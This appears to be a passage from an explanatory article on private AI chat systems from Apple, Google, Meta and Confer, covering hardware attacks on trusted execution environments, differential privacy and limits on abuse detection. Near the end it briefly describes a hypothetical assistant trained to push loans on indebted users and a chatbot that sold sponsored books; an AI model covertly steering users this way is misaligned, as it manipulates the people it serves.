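
Apple publishes the server software and gives researchers tools to run a simulated server on a Mac. It pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. But Apple has up to 90 days to publish software after adding it to the log, so phones may trust a new version for weeks before outsiders can examine it. The log would help expose a bad version but might not prevent its use. Users also depend on the phone's software, which Apple writes, to carry out the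 checks properly.

Apple's promise that its servers keep nothing covers only answering requests, the only use its description mentions. The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that the servers would have to retain data if Apple used them for training.

The move into Google's data centers gives Google custody of the hardware. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and it keeps a tamper-proof record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires confirmation from security components made by at least two independent vendors. In June it wrote that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users lacked some of them.

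### Google, Meta and Confer

Google and Meta have built similar systems around trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that isolate a computation from the rest of the machine, so even the company running the server shouldn't be able to read it. They slow computation only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from encrypting data between the main processor and the AI chip at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

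| System | Protected hardware | What it handles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers | Apple chips | Requests too complex for the device | Introduced in 2024 |
| Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud | Intel, Nvidia and Google chips | Apple's most demanding tasks | Announced in June 2026, with a summer preview |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's AI chips and AMD-based hardware | AI features on Pixel phones | Announced in November 2025 |
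| Meta's Private Processing | AMD and Nvidia chips | WhatsApp message summaries and private chats with Meta AI | Private chats still rolling out in August 2026 |

Google presents Private AI Compute as a way to use its most capable Gemini models with stronger privacy. In its technical brief, Google states that only software that has passed an attestation check can run on the protected servers and that administrators cannot access it. The servers also check one another before exchanging user data.

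Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp, where encryption already prevents the company from reading messages between people. Summarizing those messages with AI would normally require sending readable text to Meta's servers. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that people be able to keep their most sensitive chats out of AI features, which matters when someone else in a group wants to use them. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* argues that the company can enforce purpose limitation technically by controlling which code can run, since a server with no code for storing a chat or choosing ads can't do either.

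On May 13, 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, which extended the system to whole conversations. Meta says it can't read these chats, and a session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). Ordinary conversations with Meta AI don't have this protection, and Meta uses them to choose ads. In November, the Indian news outlet Madhyamam (2026) was still warning WhatsApp users that end-to-end encryption doesn't cover all their AI chats. People could easily confuse the two kinds of chat, since both are in an app known for encryption.

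Meta said outsiders could verify its system through public logs hosted by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. TechRepublic reported that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of those logs in May and found that 30 had never moved past their initial state and the other 10 had not been set up. This suggests that the outside check wasn't yet working as intended, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

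Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. It encrypts conversations with a key that it creates and stores on the user's device, and people with the technical skill can check its code, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. This kind of encryption can let users return to old chats that the service itself cannot read. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes Marlinspike's March 2026 announcement that he would build Confer's technology into Meta AI while Confer remained independent.

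### Attacks on the protected servers

Checking a server's software helps only if the check covers everything that could affect users' data. Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

In one case, the server read a settings file after it had taken the fingerprint of its code. A malicious employee could have used the file to load a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server. The attestation also contained nothing specific to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one server and stole its attestation and keys could have run a fake server anywhere, and phones would have accepted it. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and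 explained why. Trail of Bits thinks such systems can protect users, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

Flaws in the chips are harder for an operator to fix. Before a language model processes a question, the server converts each word, or part of a word, to a number by looking it up in a table. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who controls an Intel-based server can observe which parts of memory these lookups use and reconstruct the question without breaking the encryption. Protecting the AI chip doesn't help, because the lookups happen on the main processor.

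The researchers notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel explicitly excludes this kind of indirect leak from its protections. An operator can prevent it with a lookup method that produces the same memory pattern for every word. The researchers built one for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary with an acceptable loss of speed. Apple's new servers at Google use Intel processors, but Apple writes that it doesn't rely on them alone to stop such leaks. An attacker would have to change the software that controls the machine from outside the protected area, and Apple's checks also cover that software.

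AMD's protection has failed more completely. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack that gives a malicious server host full access to the protected memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The host interferes with how the processor routes data as it starts up, so the processor never sets up the table that controls access to memory but reports that it has. The host can also forge attestations, so a user's phone would get no warning. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD had known about it since August 2025 and has released patches for three generations of processors. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes Staleus, another way for a host to read and alter the protected memory.

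Meta's system uses the AMD technology that these attacks broke, and Google's also relies on AMD-based protection, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show that anyone has read real users' questions.

Someone with physical access can also put a device between the processor and its memory to capture data. SecurityWeek reported that one such attack, TEE.fail, works against recent Intel and AMD systems and defeats the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, chipmakers gave up some resistance to physical attacks to make the protection faster, so users have to trust whoever guards the building. At Google and Meta, that is the company the hardware is supposed to keep out. Apple takes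 high-resolution images of the components before sealing each of its own servers, and an independent observer monitors the process.

A successful attack on a server that keeps no record exposes only the conversations that pass through it during the attack, whereas someone who copies an ordinary chat database can get years of conversations at once.

### Studying usage without reading individual chats

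An operator can learn what people ask by having a model summarize each conversation in a line and group similar ones. Staff then see only the large groups, such as people asking for help with overdue rent. This keeps curious employees from reading individual chats, but someone has to store the conversations until the model has read them, and a thief could steal them in the meantime.

Another method adds random errors to each person's data before it leaves the phone. Suppose an operator wants to know how many users asked about debt this week. Each phone flips a virtual coin and reports the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone flips again to choose between yes and no. Phones whose users asked about debt therefore report yes 75% of the time, and all other phones report yes 25% of the time.

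If *t* is the true share of users who asked, the expected share of yes reports is 0.25 + 0.5*t*. When 30% of phones report yes, the operator can work out that *t* is about 10%. With a million phones, this estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the truth.

A list of the individual answers would be of little use to a blackmailer, since three-quarters of the people marked yes never asked about debt. But it could still help a lender choose whom to target, because the quarter who did ask is two and a half times the overall share. Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If phones reported the same lasting fact every day for 30 days with fresh coin flips, people for whom it was true would average 22.5 yeses and everyone else 7.5, so the two groups would be easy to tell apart.

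Differential privacy is a formal way to measure how much such a method protects people. It sets a limit on how much one person's data can change the chance of any result, usually written as a factor of *e*^*ε*. In the coin example the factor is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3, so *ε* is about 1.1. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy, but the operator needs data from more people to get an equally accurate estimate.

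Random errors do little to stop an operator from training on the data, because the errors cancel out across many people. An operator could use the coin method to learn which of two sales pitches more often led to a purchase, then use that pitch on everybody.

### Profile use, training use and theft

The designs differ in what they protect against:

| Safeguard | Profile use | Training use | Theft |
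|---|---|---|---|
| Model and chats on the user's device | The operator can't build a profile from the text, but software on the device can use it | The operator has no text to train on | A thief must get into each device |
| Server that discards the text | The operator gets no history to profile | Prevented while the server only answers requests | No old chats to steal, but an attacker could read new ones |
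| Stored chats encrypted with the user's key | The operator can't read the history | The operator can't train on text it can't read | A copy is useless without the key |
| Random errors added on the device | Individual guesses become unreliable | The operator can still learn what works on people in general | The reports reveal little about anyone |

These protections don't help if the text leaks another way. For example, a tracker on the chat page can copy a question before the app encrypts it. Removing names or rewording questions offers weaker protection, because the remaining text often still describes the person.

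Even when an operator can't read a log, its software can also still use it. An assistant on a phone could find notes about its user's debts and recommend a loan without the operator ever seeing the notes. Phone assistants are getting access to more personal data. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the new Siri needs deep access to data that Apple had long kept separate, so that it can run errands across apps. Researchers who inspected an assistant's published code might find an instruction to promote loans, but they would have much more trouble detecting a preference for loans that the operator had trained into the model. A chatbot can also steer someone within a single conversation without any stored data, as the one that sold sponsored books did.

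Storing chats on the device helps least against people who can get access to it. A partner who knows the passcode, police who seize and unlock the phone, and a hacker who installs spyware can all read the history. For someone planning to leave an abusive partner, a log on a company's server might well be safer than one on a shared tablet. A chatbot's memory makes this worse by collecting the important facts in one place. Incognito Chat avoids much of the problem by ending the session when the phone locks, though users can still save screenshots. Its users also lose the benefits of a chatbot that remembers them.

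### The cost to abuse detection

An operator that can't read conversations can't easily tell who is misusing its chatbot. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* sums up the problem with Incognito Chat as "cannot read, cannot moderate", although automated moderation continues inside the protected server. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the chatbot steers people away from harmful topics, refuses to answer if necessary and can eventually stop responding (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*).

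This works best when one conversation is enough to reveal the harm. A fraudster can ask for a fake invoice in one session and a polite payment reminder in the next, and neither request looks suspicious on its own. If Anthropic's servers had discarded every session and hidden who sent each request, the company would have been far less likely to catch the criminal who used Claude against 17 organizations.

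Keeping no record can also protect an operator from lawsuits, because it may never learn what its chatbot told someone. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the possible legal result "no knowledge, no liability". An operator could reduce this problem by letting users send it a conversation when something goes wrong. That would help people the chatbot had treated badly, but fraudsters would have no reason to report themselves.
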